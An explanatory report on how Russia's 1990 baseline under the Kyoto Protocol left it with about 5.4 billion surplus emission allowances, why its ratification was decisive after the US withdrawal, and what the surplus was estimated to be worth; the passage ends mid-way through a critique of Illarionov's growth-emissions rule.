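# Russia's surplus emission allowances and its ratification of the Kyoto Protocol

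## How did Kyoto's limits work, and why was Russia's ratification decisive?

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty adopted in December 1997, set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised states for 2008 to 2012 and let those states trade emission allowances. Russia's limit equalled its 1990 emissions, but its industry had shrunk so much since then that it stood to receive far more allowances than it needed. After the United States abandoned the treaty in 2001, the other industrialised states could not bring it into force without Russia. Russia ratified it in November 2004, six months after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

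### Targets and allowances

Kyoto built on a looser treaty, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), in which industrialised states agreed to try to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Those states are listed in Annex I of the convention and include Russia, Ukraine and other formerly communist countries as well as the rich democracies. In 1995 the convention's members decided that this aim was inadequate and opened talks on binding limits. They agreed at the outset that developing countries would take on no new commitments, which later became the main argument of Kyoto's American opponents.

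Annex B of the Protocol sets an emission limit, expressed as a percentage, for each state it lists. The text appears in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on Its Third Session* (1998). Annex B covers nearly the same states as Annex I, the climate convention's list of industrialised countries. According to Depledge (2000), in *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol*, a drafting history written for the convention's secretariat, negotiators left out Belarus and Turkey because neither had yet joined the convention.

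Each percentage applies to the state's emissions in a past year, called its baseline or base year. For most states, including Russia, that year was 1990. Countries in transition from communism could use a different year or period, and Hungary did. The EU's entry in Annex B is 92, meaning 92% of base-year emissions, which most accounts describe as an 8% cut. Russia's entry is 100, which required no cut from its 1990 level. Together, the targets were supposed to bring the group's emissions at least 5% below their 1990 level.

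Article 3 of the Protocol turns the percentage into a quantity:

assigned amount = Annex B percentage × base-year emissions × 5

Kyoto's first commitment period ran for five years, from 2008 to 2012, so each state's total allowance was five times its yearly limit. Each state issued its total as assigned amount units (AAUs), each of which is an allowance to emit one tonne of CO2 equivalent. For gases other than CO2, the tonnage is the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming over a century. Japan's base-year emissions were about 1.26 billion tonnes. Its target was 94% of that, or 1.19 billion tonnes a year, which gave it 5.93 billion AAUs over the five years. Russia's base-year emissions were about 3.32 billion tonnes, and its target was 100%, so it received five times that amount, 16.62 billion AAUs.

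The AAU stocks below come from the UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amount*, and the shares in the last column come from the table of 1990 emissions that the conference attached to its 1998 report.

| Party | Target, relative to base year | AAUs for 2008–2012 | Share of Annex I CO2 in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (15 members) | −8% | 19.62 billion | 24.2% |
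| United States | −7% | none (never ratified) | 36.1% |
| Japan | −6% | 5.93 billion | 8.5% |
| Russia | 0% | 16.62 billion | 17.4% |
| Ukraine | 0% | 4.60 billion | not counted |
| Australia | +8% | under review in 2008 | 2.1% |

Russia's stock of AAUs came to 85% of the whole EU's. If Russia had accepted the EU's 8% cut, it would have received about 1.3 billion fewer. But it gained more from the baseline, because the formula did not depend on what a state was emitting in 1997, when it agreed to its target, or on what it was likely to emit in 2008.

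A state met its obligation if, at the end of the five years, it held at least one allowance for each tonne it had emitted. Only the five-year total counted, so a state could offset high emissions in one year with lower emissions in another. A state with allowances left over could ask to carry them into a later period, or it could sell them. Article 17 let any Annex B state transfer AAUs to any other, which lowered the seller's limit and raised the buyer's by the same amount.

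Trading redistributes the group's combined limit without changing it, as the UNFCCC manual points out. This is harmless if every seller has cut emissions to have something to sell. But if a seller has more allowances than it would have needed anyway, the buyer can emit more without anyone emitting less. The safeguards against this were weak. The Protocol says that trading must be "supplemental to domestic actions". The manual interprets this to mean that a state should make a significant part of the effort at home, but also confirms that a state could buy an unlimited number of units. Each seller had to keep a minimum reserve of units, which limited how many it could sell, but the reserve was meant to stop sellers from selling allowances they would need themselves.

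States could also earn credits from projects abroad. In joint implementation, one capped state paid for an emission-cutting project in another, and the host converted some of its own AAUs into credits for the investor, which left the group's total unchanged. Projects in developing countries, under the clean development mechanism, added new credits to the total, as did forests and farmland that absorbed CO2. McLean and Stone report in *The Kyoto Protocol*, a study of the bargaining over the treaty, that the average target after Kyoto was 96.6% of 1990 emissions. After a 2001 conference in Marrakesh settled the rules for forest and land credits, the effective average was 101%. By then the limits hardly required the group as a whole to cut emissions, though individual states still had to make real cuts.

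### The rule for entry into force

A state that signed the Protocol became bound by its target only after it had ratified and the treaty had taken effect. Under Article 25, the treaty would take effect on the ninetieth day after at least 55 members of the convention had ratified, including Annex I states that together accounted for at least 55% of Annex I's CO2 emissions in 1990.

To prevent disputes over the second test, the conference fixed the figures in a table. The table covers only CO2, leaves out land use and forestry, and includes only the 34 Annex I states that had sent in their first national reports by 11 December 1997. Their emissions total 13.73 billion tonnes. Ukraine had sent no report, so its ratification could never count towards the 55%.

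The United States, Japan and Norway pressed for a test based on emissions. According to Depledge, Russia proposed reusing the rule of the 1992 convention, which counted only ratifications. The EU, Switzerland and an alliance of small island states also wanted to count only ratifications, though they proposed different numbers. At Kyoto, Japan and Canada asked for an emissions threshold of 75%, while the developing countries would accept no more than 50%. Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, insisted on a footnote warning ministers that 75% would give one state a veto. The footnote did not name the United States, but it was the only state with large enough emissions.

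Estrada moved to 60% and then to 55%, partly to make it harder for one or two countries to block the treaty. In the final session Canada tried to raise the figure to 65% and Japan to 60%, but Estrada ruled that there was no consensus for a change and kept it at 55%. Of the three largest emitters, the United States could still have blocked the treaty together with either the EU or Russia. Depledge remarks that any two of the three could have done so, but the EU and Russia together held only 41.6%, and a blocking pair needed more than 45%.

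### Why the United States withdrew

American support was doubtful from the start. Before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel Resolution, which opposed any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or that limited emissions for industrialised states but not developing ones. The 1995 negotiating mandate had already ruled out limits for developing states. McLean and Stone write that European negotiators thought the resolution was a bargaining tactic and assumed that President Clinton could find the votes. Clinton judged that he could not, and never submitted the treaty to the Senate.

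His successor, George W. Bush, ended the uncertainty within weeks of taking office. In his *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), dated 13 March, Bush said he opposed the treaty because it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy. On 28 March he announced that the United States would not implement it. In *Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Coon (2001) records that Bush also cited a domestic energy crisis, gaps in the science and the lack of affordable technology for capturing CO2.

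### The arithmetic after 2001

Russia became pivotal, meaning that the Protocol could not take effect without it, when the United States withdrew in March 2001. The Protocol required ratification by Annex I states that accounted for at least 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Before the withdrawal, the other Annex I states could have reached 82.6% without Russia. Losing the American share of 36.1 points left them with at most 46.5%.

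| Annex I states that ratify | Share of 1990 CO2 | Reaches 55%? |
|---|---|---|
| All except Russia | 82.6% | yes |
| All except the United States | 63.9% | yes |
| All except the United States and Russia | 46.5% | no |
| Those that had ratified by May 2004 | 44.2% | no |
| The same states plus Russia | 61.6% | yes |

The 44.2% figure comes from *Putin moves Russia towards ratifying the Kyoto Protocol* (Environment News Service, 2004). It is the sum of the official table's rounded shares; the tonnages give 44.4%. Australia accounts for almost all of the gap between this and the 46.5% that was theoretically available. *Kyoto Protocol to come into force following ratification by Russia*, by the law firm CMS, lists the states that had signed but not ratified in late 2004 as Australia, Croatia, Liechtenstein, Monaco and the United States. Croatia is not in the official table, and the shares of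 Liechtenstein and Monaco both round to zero. Even if Australia had ratified, the treaty would have been more than eight points short of the emissions threshold. It already had enough countries, with 128 parties by the time Russia joined, more than twice the number it needed.

Including Ukraine, whose report was missing, would not have solved the problem either. Its AAUs imply base-year emissions of about 921 million tonnes of all gases. Counting all of that as CO2 overstates Ukraine's share, but even with that amount added to both the ratifiers' emissions and the total, all countries except the United States and Russia together account for just under 50%.

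Estrada's choice of threshold mattered more. At the 65% that Canada wanted, the treaty could not have entered into force without the United States, even with Russia's ratification, because all the remaining states together accounted for only 63.9% of the emissions that counted towards it. Under the simple count of ratifying countries that Russia itself had proposed, its ratification would have been one among many. Russia would still have been indispensable at the 50% that developing countries favoured.

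Without the United States, the treaty could not reach the 55% threshold unless both Russia and the EU, with its 24.2%, ratified. Once Australia had stayed out as well, Japan's 8.5% was also necessary. The EU and Japan had already ratified, so by 2004 Russia was the only undecided state whose ratification could carry the total past 55%, and it could ask for something in return.

Russia's 17.4% is its share of the CO2 that Annex I states emitted in 1990, though accounts of the episode often describe it as a share of the world's emissions. An early draft of Article 25 used a threshold of three billion tonnes of carbon, or 11 billion tonnes of CO2, which Depledge describes as just under half of global carbon emissions. On that basis, Russia's 2.39 billion tonnes of CO2 made up roughly a tenth of the world total. The American figure of 36.1% is also a share of Annex I emissions. In a 2001 speech,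 printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, Bush put the United States at almost 20% of the world's greenhouse emissions.

The Protocol took effect on 16 February 2005, the ninetieth day after Russia deposited its ratification document. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, received the document in Nairobi on 18 November 2004 and announced the effective date that same day, in the United Nations' *Entry into force of Kyoto Protocol, following Russia’s ratification, historic step forward* (2004). McLean and Stone incorrectly give 2004, the year Russia ratified the Protocol, as the year it came into force.

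## How did the 1990 baseline leave Russia with surplus allowances?

Russia's emissions fell by a third between 1990 and 1995, two years before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol. The UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of the Russian Federation* (2008) lists emissions of 3.32 billion tonnes in 1990, 2.20 billion in 1995 and 2.01 billion in 2000. Because Russia's target was 100% of its 1990 level, it could have increased its emissions by half from their 1995 level and still complied.

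Russia's emissions fell because its economy collapsed, not because of climate policy. *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 2001) traces the fall to the disarray that followed the end of central planning. Emissions peaked in the late 1980s and dropped steeply in the early 1990s. Output was still shrinking later in the decade, by 3.4% in 1996 and 4.9% in 1998, according to *The Kyoto Protocol: 'Hot Air' for Russia?* (Paltsev, 2000). By 2004, emissions from energy, which had made up four-fifths of the 1990 total, were 36% below their 1990 level, and those from agriculture were 55% below. Among the main sectors, only waste had higher emissions than in 1990, by 7%.

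The recovery did little to close the gap. According to *The Dead Souls* (Korppoo and Spencer, 2009), emissions had grown by about 1% a year since 1999 but were still 34% below their 1990 level in 2007. Russia would have used up its allowances only if emissions had grown by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2010.

### Russia's own emissions, not the Soviet Union's

Russia's baseline covered Russia alone. Annex B gave targets to five of the fifteen former Soviet republics: Russia, Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The other ten received no allowances. Each of the five had its own baseline, and the UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Ukraine* (2007) is the Ukrainian counterpart of the Russian review.

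The emissions figures also show that Russia's baseline cannot have covered all fifteen Soviet republics. Paltsev compares Russia's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, about 2.37 billion tonnes, with a US energy department figure of 3.79 billion for the whole Soviet Union. Russia's final baseline of 3.32 billion tonnes is smaller than that Soviet figure, even though it includes methane and the other Kyoto gases as well as carbon dioxide. Victor and colleagues estimate that Russia produced 63% of Soviet emissions and Ukraine 17%.

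The confusion may come from the underlying statistics. According to the UNFCCC reviewers, the Russian statistics agency's energy accounts for 1990 covered all the Soviet republics. Economists added to the confusion by modelling the former Soviet Union as a single region, because their trade data did not separate the republics. Paltsev himself used this region to represent Russia and Ukraine.

### Calculating the surplus

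Russia's surplus was the part of its 16.62 billion AAUs that it did not need to cover its emissions. Anyone could make a rough estimate of the surplus before the commitment period began. Emissions in 2006 were about 2.19 billion tonnes, so five years at 2.2 billion would use 11 billion AAUs and leave 5.6 billion. The UNFCCC's *Final compilation and accounting report for the Russian Federation* (2016) gives actual emissions for 2008 to 2012 of 11.19 billion tonnes:

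16.62 billion − 11.19 billion = 5.43 billion AAUs

Russia's emissions averaged 2.24 billion tonnes a year, or 67% of the baseline, so almost a third of its allowances were surplus. The total surplus exceeded the estimates that Korppoo and Spencer collected, which ranged from 3.3 to 4 billion tonnes in 2008 and from 3.5 to 5 billion a year later, after the financial crisis had cut Russian output.

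Foreign-funded projects to cut emissions in Russia probably explain a small part of the gap. The UNFCCC's *Total quantities of Kyoto Protocol units by account type*, a summary of Russia's registry at the end of 2017, implies that about 0.26 billion AAUs had left Russia's stock by then, most of them presumably converted into joint implementation credits. The economic collapse explains nearly all the rest of the gap.

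Russia's baseline rose twice before it became final in early 2008, more than three years after ratification. The table compares the allocation resulting from each of the three baselines with the same final emissions.

| Base-year emissions | Where the figure comes from | AAUs for 2008–2012 | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.99 billion tonnes | UN table, still in use in November 2007 | 14.95 billion | 3.76 billion |
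| 3.22 billion tonnes | Russia's initial report, February 2007 | 16.08 billion | 4.89 billion |
| 3.32 billion tonnes | Revised during the UN review, January 2008 | 16.62 billion | 5.43 billion |

The two revisions together added 1.67 billion AAUs to Russia's allocation. The net gain was probably smaller, because adding a source that Russia had left out of its 1990 figure would usually raise the estimates of its later emissions too. In the second revision, however, the 1990 estimate rose by 107 million tonnes while the estimate for 2004 fell by 26 million.

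The second revision gave Russia an extra 535 million AAUs, which the newspaper Business Recorder compared to France's entire annual emissions. According to the reviewers' figures, almost all of the increase in the 1990 baseline came from fugitive emissions, which are leaks and releases from mines, wells and pipelines. These rose by 31%, or 101 million tonnes, mainly because Russia added categories it had omitted. Business Recorder instead attributed the change to Soviet-era data that had understated emissions from energy industries, manufacturing, construction and transport, but the reviewers' estimate for burning fuel rose by only 0.02%.

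The reviewers accepted the new baseline but could check it only to a limited extent. More than 80% of Russia's emission estimates depended on detailed energy accounts that Russia, unlike any other Annex I state, classified as "for internal use only". The reviewers could look at the 1990 accounts with Russian experts present, but they received no copy and could not see the accounts for any other year. They did not accuse Russia of inflating the baseline, but they found many gaps and calculation errors in the inventory and asked Russia to correct methods that might overstate emissions in 1990 or understate them in recent years.

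### The bargaining in 1997

Depledge shows that the United States, the EU, Japan, the developing countries and the small island states all based their proposals on a 1990 baseline. Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, are right that Russia and Ukraine insisted on 1990 even though their emissions had since fallen substantially, but their account makes the choice sound more contested than it was. The main alternatives were an average of 1988 to 1992, which failed partly because data from before 1990 were incomplete, and 1995, which Japan tried to revive. Estrada, who chaired the talks, did not want to reopen one of the few points on which governments had agreed early.

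A 1995 baseline would have eliminated the surplus. At 100% of its 1995 emissions, Russia would have received about 11.0 billion AAUs, slightly fewer than the 11.19 billion it turned out to need. But Russia would hardly have accepted the same percentage with that baseline, and other states would have renegotiated theirs too.

Russia had to bargain over the percentage. Early in 1997 it proposed that the richer states make further cuts while the formerly communist states only held their emissions at the 1990 level. The formerly communist states would keep that limit until their income per head caught up with the rest of Annex I. At Kyoto, Estrada set a deadline for governments to submit their numbers. When none submitted a new one in time, he drew up his own list, with a 5% cut for Russia and Ukraine and an 8% cut for the eastern European states applying to join the EU.

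After two days of private lobbying and late drafting, Russia had a target of 0%. Near the end of the last session, Estrada asked delegations to bring their final figures to the podium. The secretariat copied them into the blank annex, and the conference adopted it without debating Russia's number. Nine of the 41 parties ended up with targets different from those on Estrada's list, including weaker ones for Russia, Ukraine, Poland, Hungary and Australia. Estrada had hoped to announce a collective cut of 6%, but the changes by Russia and Ukraine reduced it to 5%.

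This concession was worth about 0.83 billion AAUs to Russia. Even with Estrada's 5% cut, Russia would have had a surplus of 4.6 billion. Eliminating the surplus would have required a cut of about 33%, four times the EU's.

The special provisions for states in transition from communism had little effect on Russia's target. The option of a different base year mainly helped Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania, which in 1996 had obtained base years from before their economies collapsed. Victor and colleagues estimate that emissions in those years were 15% to 17% higher than in 1990. As a result, eastern Europe's combined target, nominally a 7% cut, allowed emissions 3.3% above the 1990 level.

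Another provision allows these states "a certain degree of flexibility" in their other obligations, such as reporting, but not in their emission targets. Russia tried to remove this exclusion, but Estrada refused to reopen the text. The change would have given Russia leeway if it exceeded its limit. Russia's surplus therefore came from the ordinary rule that applied to most of Annex B and from the unusual fall in its emissions.

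### Gift or forecasting error?

The surplus might have been a deliberate inducement to Russia, or negotiators might have expected its economy to recover in time to use the allowances. The forecasts give some support to the second explanation. According to *Russia's Role in the Kyoto Protocol* (Bernard, Paltsev and colleagues, 2003), Russia's 1998 report to the UN projected emissions in 2010 at 90% to 92% of the 1990 level, while the US energy department projected only 72% for the former Soviet Union. Applied to Russia's final allocation, the Russian range implies a surplus of 1.3 to 1.7 billion AAUs, while the American figure implies about 4.7 billion.

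The American projection dates from 2002 and covers fifteen countries, so this contrast does not show that Washington knew in 1997 what Moscow did not. Victor and colleagues report that earlier projections from the department had shown a smaller surplus. Its analysts raised their estimate as the recession proved longer and deeper than they had expected, and as the region switched from coal to natural gas, which produces less carbon dioxide.

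Russia's official forecasts also changed. Paltsev compares three sets of projections that Russia sent to the UN. They put carbon dioxide emissions in 2010 at 96% of the 1990 level in the 1995 submission, 107% in the 1997 submission and 89% in the 1999 submission. If Russia believed the 1997 figure, it went to Kyoto expecting to need more allowances than a target at the 1990 level would provide. But it also had a reason to forecast high, because that made a lenient target look like a real limit.

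Independent modellers were no closer to agreement. In the studies Paltsev compared, projections of the former Soviet region's emissions in 2010 ranged from about 75% to more than 150% of the 1990 level. Victor and colleagues explain that many long-range models reported only every ten years or started from a base year before the collapse, and that even shorter-range forecasts underestimated the recession. In their central scenario, Russia had a surplus equivalent to 3.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fuel over the five years. In their scenario with rapid growth and heavy coal use, the surplus was only 33 million tonnes.

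Although the size of the surplus was uncertain, the EU foresaw the problem. Depledge records that at the negotiating session of July and August 1997, more than four months before the Kyoto conference ended, the EU warned that states could meet their targets by buying reductions that had already happened, especially in the formerly communist countries. A clause in the draft would have addressed this by preventing states from trading on the basis of emission levels they had reached before the trading system began. Estrada included the clause in his October text but removed it on 9 December, the day he circulated his list of targets.

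The removal of that clause is the best evidence that governments knowingly left Russia with surplus allowances to sell. It is weaker evidence that they meant to favor Russia in particular. Russia had no veto, because the United States had not yet withdrawn, and Estrada's list had proposed a tougher target for Russia than the one it eventually got. Most plausibly, negotiators expected a surplus, disagreed about its size, and accepted it partly to secure an agreement on trading.

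### Who wanted Russia to be able to sell?

The United States was the main advocate of trading. Timothy Wirth, a senior State Department official, announced in 1996 that the country would seek a trading system alongside binding targets. It also promoted five-year limits, which make trading easier, and joined Russia and New Zealand in proposing that states be allowed to carry unused allowances into later periods. Trading was in its interest because, as Bernard and colleagues note, its cheapest way to comply would have involved buying large amounts of allowances from Russia.

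By Paltsev's figures, the group that favoured unrestricted trading, led by the United States and including Japan, Canada and Russia, needed to cut its projected 2010 emissions by 14%, while the EU and its eastern European associates needed to cut theirs by 8%. This difference helps to explain why the group and the EU disagreed about trading. Developing countries objected to trading itself, because they thought it would turn an obligation to reduce emissions into a right to emit. Their opposition almost made the conference fail on its last night, and Estrada saved the trading provision by moving it into a separate article and leaving the rules for later.

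In 1999 the EU proposed limits on both purchases and sales of allowances. The limit on sales came to about 5% of a state's baseline emissions over the five-year commitment period, which would have let Russia sell roughly 0.8 billion allowances. A state could exceed the limit only by proving that it had cut emissions through its own efforts since 1993. Critics doubted anyone could verify such a claim, since it required an estimate of what emissions would have been without those efforts.

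Paltsev tested the proposal with an economic model in which the United States took part in the treaty. He concluded that a cap on trade would hardly reduce world emissions, because Russia would emit more at home if it could not sell. In his central scenario, the cap lowered the world total by about 11 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In his low-growth scenario, however, the cap lowered it by about 840 million tonnes a year. That scenario assumed slower growth, so Russia's emissions without any climate policy were 69% of their 1990 level, close to what actually happened. The EU's objection was therefore stronger than his conclusion suggests, at least while the United States was a likely buyer.

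The proposal never became a binding limit. Bernard and colleagues observe that the EU softened its opposition after the United States withdrew in 2001. By then, the EU needed Russia to ratify the protocol.

### The forest credit

Russia used its new position within months. In July 2001, at a conference in Bonn, governments agreed to cap the credit that each state could claim for carbon absorbed by managed forests. They set Russia's cap at 17.63 million tonnes of carbon a year. Russia asked for more, and that November the conference in Marrakesh raised the cap to 33 million tonnes:

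33 million × 44/12 = 121 million tonnes of CO2 a year

Over the five years, Russia's forest credit came to 605 million tonnes, of which the increase agreed at Marrakesh accounted for about 282 million. The whole credit was only a ninth the size of the AAU surplus. But Russia won the larger credit when the treaty could no longer enter into force without Russian ratification, which had not been the case when it obtained the baseline in 1997.

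The credit was also based on much less reliable measurements than the limits on industrial emissions. Russia's inventory recorded land use and forestry as a net source of 365 million tonnes in 2000 and a net sink of 362 million in 2003. Paltsev cites a study by Nilsson and colleagues in which estimates of Russia's net emissions in 1990, including forests and soils, ranged from net absorption of 0.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to net emissions of 4.8 billion. A fixed cap limited how much credit Russia could claim, but did not establish whether Russia's actions had caused the forests to absorb that much.

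Kyoto's accounts record these credits as removal units, separately from AAUs. At the end of 2017 Russia's registry held 627 million of them, after it had cancelled another 73 million to cover emissions from land use. The total is higher than 605 million because the Marrakesh cap did not apply to every kind of forest credit. Russia surrendered only AAUs to meet its target. The remaining removal units and the 5.43 billion surplus AAUs together gave Russia about 6 billion units more than it needed.

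## What was the surplus worth to Russia?

Russia could earn money from its surplus only if other states needed to buy allowances, and the largest likely buyer was the United States. Before the United States withdrew, economists valued the surplus at tens of billions of dollars over the five-year first commitment period. By 2004 a consultancy estimated Russia's likely income at $150 million to $2 billion a year. President Putin's chief economic adviser expected no income because he thought economic growth would use up the allowances.

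### Estimates before the American withdrawal

Victor and colleagues used six scenarios for the world's energy system, with different rates of economic growth and mixes of fuel. For each, they compared Russia's projected carbon dioxide emissions from fuel in 2008 to 2012 with its Kyoto limit, and found surpluses of 9 to 877 million tonnes of carbon. They then applied three possible prices of $20, $50 and $150 per tonne of carbon, or about $5.50, $14 and $41 per tonne of CO2. The lowest matched the price in a study by the US government's Council of Economic Advisers, but many analysts thought that study underestimated what it would cost states to cut emissions. For the highest, they assumed that the market would work badly.

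The table converts their surpluses to CO2 and multiplies them by their prices, in 1990 dollars.

| Scenario | Russian surplus, 2008–2012 | Value at $5.50 | Value at $14 | Value at $41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High growth, mainly coal | 0.03 billion tonnes | unrealistic | $0.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| High growth, mainly oil and gas | 0.37 billion tonnes | $2 billion | $5 billion | $15 billion |
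| High growth, shift away from fossil fuels | 1.35 billion tonnes | $7 billion | $18 billion | $55 billion |
| Moderate growth (central case) | 3.22 billion tonnes | $18 billion | $44 billion | $132 billion |
| Strong climate policy (two versions) | 1.95 and 2.02 billion tonnes | little or nothing | unrealistic | unrealistic |

In the central case, the combined Russian and Ukrainian surplus is worth between $22 billion and $170 billion, or $4 billion to $34 billion a year. By comparison, Russia's natural gas exports earned about $10 billion in 1997.

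Russia's surplus was worth so much in the central case because weak growth in the former Soviet Union left many allowances unused, while stronger growth in the West created demand for them. In the coal-heavy scenario, allowances would be expensive, but Russia would have almost none to spare. With strong climate policy, Russia would have plenty to spare, but the industrialised states as a group would already be below their limits and would not need them.

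Victor and colleagues also argued that the surplus could lose most of its value even with the United States in the treaty. Developing countries could cut emissions cheaply, and credits from projects there might hold the price to a few dollars per tonne of carbon. The surplus would then bring in perhaps $10 billion or less over the five years. They also doubted that governments would ratify a treaty that gave Russia and Ukraine so large a windfall. Critics called the surplus "hot air" because selling it would not reduce emissions.

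### What the American withdrawal did to demand

In the same study's central case, the regions that needed to buy were short of 9.9 billion allowances over the five years, and North America accounted for 6.7 billion of them. Western Europe and the industrialised states of the Pacific needed only 3.15 billion, slightly less than Russia's surplus alone. Canada, which stayed in the treaty, would have added some demand, but Ukraine and eastern Europe together had another 2.1 billion surplus allowances. With the United States out, the sellers could have covered every buyer's shortfall without anyone cutting emissions, so open competition would have pushed the price towards zero.

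Russia did not have to sell everything, however. Bernard and colleagues, a French, Swiss and American team whose 2003 report came out of MIT, modelled how much it should sell. In their model, Russia and Ukraine act as a single seller and choose how many allowances to sell and how far to cut emissions at home in each period up to 2040. They try to maximise the total, over all periods, of

e^(−it) × (r + g − c)

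Here r is the revenue from selling allowances, c is the cost of cutting emissions at home, and g is the gain or loss from changes in the prices of exports and imports, mainly oil and gas. The factor e^(−it) discounts later years at a rate i of 5%. Sales in each period cannot exceed the stock of allowances, which grows with the surplus and with any emission cuts. The seller can save unused allowances for later.

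The term g gives Russia a reason not to hold back too many allowances. If it sells fewer, the buyers have to burn less fuel, and the prices of Russia's oil and gas exports fall. The team estimated the size of this effect and the buyers' demand for allowances with two models of the world economy, MIT's EPPA and the French GEMINI-E3. They published total gains only for GEMINI-E3. Each figure is the gain over a case where Kyoto applies but states cannot trade allowances.

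| How Russia and Ukraine sell | Gain with the US in the treaty | Gain with the US out |
|---|---|---|
| Competitively, without holding back | $389 billion | $147 billion |
| Holding back to maximise each period's gain | $406 billion | $239 billion |
| Holding back and saving allowances for later | $411 billion | $267 billion |

The American withdrawal cut the gain from competitive sales by 62%. Holding back allowances recovered about half the loss. With the United States in the treaty, the same strategy added at most $22 billion, or 6%. An earlier study that Victor and colleagues cite similarly found that, with the United States taking part, a cartel of Russia and eastern Europe could raise the price from about $20 to $29 per tonne of CO2 but would increase its profit by only 10%.

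### Why withholding pays more with fewer buyers

Suppose Russia has 100 allowances. In a large market, it can sell them all for $20 each and earn $2,000. If it sells only half, the price might rise to $25, but Russia would earn only $1,250. In a small market, selling all 100 might push the price down to $4, and Russia would earn $400. If it sells only half, the price might rise to $15, and Russia would earn $750.

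The markets differ because in the large one Russia can meet only part of the buyers' needs. Buyers there have to make costly cuts at home whatever Russia does, which keeps the price of allowances up. In the small market, Russia's allowances would cover nearly everything the buyers need, so the last ones sold would go to states that could make cheap cuts instead. Withholding those allowances loses Russia little revenue and raises the price of the rest.

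In the EPPA and GEMINI-E3 models, American participation added 1.1 to 1.5 billion tonnes of CO2 to yearly demand for allowances, roughly twice the 0.68 billion tonnes that EPPA projected for the Russian and Ukrainian surplus in 2010. Bernard and colleagues add that withholding allowances reduced oil and gas income less without the United States than with it, when the lost energy revenue largely cancelled the benefit of a higher allowance price. Other studies they reviewed generally found that, without the United States, Russia and Ukraine should sell only about half of their surplus, at prices between $5.50 and $15.50 per tonne of CO2.

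These gains run to 2040 and assume that the Kyoto limits never change, so they don't measure what the 2008 to 2012 surplus was worth. The projected surplus shrinks to 0.15 billion tonnes a year by 2020, so most later sales would have to come from emission cuts or saved allowances. The comparison also overstates what Russia gained by ratifying. If Kyoto applied without trading, Russia would lose money because its customers would buy less oil and gas. But Kyoto could not take effect without Russia's ratification, so Russia would have avoided that loss by staying out.

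The strategy also depended on other governments. Russia needed Ukraine to cooperate, because Ukraine could otherwise sell its own surplus while Russia held back. There were already signs in 2003 that the EU, Canada and Japan might refuse to buy surplus allowances. Competition from credits generated by projects in developing countries worried the team less. When they varied the supply of these credits, the price hardly moved in the short run, though it fell in later decades. They admitted that their figures for this supply were highly speculative, because governments had not finished writing the rules.

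*Hot Air for Sale* (2006) examined another way for Russia to use its market power. The EU had by then opened an emissions market for power stations and factories, separate from the market in which governments would trade Kyoto allowances. If the two stayed separate, Russia could gain by joining the EU scheme and charging a different price in each market, as long as buyers in the cheaper market could not resell in the more expensive one. The EU would meet its target at lower cost, but partly because it would use more of Russia's surplus in place of real cuts.

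### The estimates in 2004

Shortly before Russia ratified, forecasts of its income from emissions trading were far lower than in 2001. Henry and Sundstrom cite a 2004 report by the consultancy Cambridge Economic Policy Associates, which expected $150 million to $2 billion a year. They contrast this with earlier estimates of $4 billion to $35 billion a year for Russia, but that range comes from Victor and colleagues, whose figures include Ukraine. AFP's *Russian could net 10-bln-dollar windfall from Kyoto* (2004) reports that Point Carbon, a Norwegian carbon-market analysis firm, estimated Russia could earn up to $10 billion by 2012 if it sold shrewdly.

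| Estimate | Seller | Income per year, 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Victor and colleagues, central case | Russia and Ukraine | $4–34 billion |
| The same case, Russia's part | Russia | $4–26 billion |
| Cambridge Economic Policy Associates | Russia | $0.15–2 billion |
| Point Carbon, spread over five years | Russia | up to $2 billion |

Russia's actual surplus was about 1.09 billion AAUs a year. The consultancy's range works out to $0.14 to $1.84 per AAU, which implies either very low prices or very few sales. The 2001 central case underestimated the surplus, partly because it left out gases other than CO2. Even at that case's lowest price, the actual surplus would have been worth about $30 billion. The later forecasts were lower because demand had fallen, and Russia's supply had little effect on them.

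### Would growth use up the allowances?

Andrei Illarionov, Putin's chief economic adviser, rejected all these forecasts. In December 2003 he told reporters that Russia would have to buy allowances to keep growing and that the idea of earning money from them was "a myth", according to The Moscow Times' *Illarionov Makes His Case On Kyoto*. Putin wanted to double GDP within a decade, which requires growth of 7.2% a year. Illarionov said that in the countries he had analysed, each 1% of GDP growth came with a 2% rise in CO2 emissions. Henry and Sundstrom report that in August 2004 his Institute of Economic Analysis argued that Russia could stay below its 1990 emissions until 2012 only if GDP grew by no more than 1.25% a year.

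In November 2004, the month Russia ratified, Illarionov and Pivovarova argued in *Economic Consequences of Ratification of the Kyoto Protocol by the Russian Federation* that a legal limit on emissions also limits the size of the economy. Emissions equal GDP multiplied by carbon intensity, the amount of CO2 emitted per unit of GDP, and they argued that carbon intensity can fall only so fast. The arithmetic is correct, but how tight the limit is depends on how fast carbon intensity can fall.

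Illarionov's rule that each 1% of economic growth brought 2% more CO2 implied that emissions per unit of GDP would rise. A European Commission official told The Moscow Times that the rule was "absolutely counterintuitive", because it meant that Russia would become less efficient as it grew. Igor Leshukov, director of an institute of international affairs in St Petersburg, objected that there was no market for a revival of Soviet heavy industry and that any new plants would use better technology. Illarionov had some support from Ksenia Yudayeva of the Carnegie Moscow Center, who thought that emissions might return to their 1990 level by 2008.

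The most detailed criticism of the rule came from Benito Müller, a climate policy researcher at Oxford. Müller (2004), in *Not Even Wrong*, reproduces the chart behind it, which plots GDP growth against emissions growth in 47 middle-income countries from 1960 to 2000. The trend line is

GDP growth = 0.44 × emissions growth + 1.17

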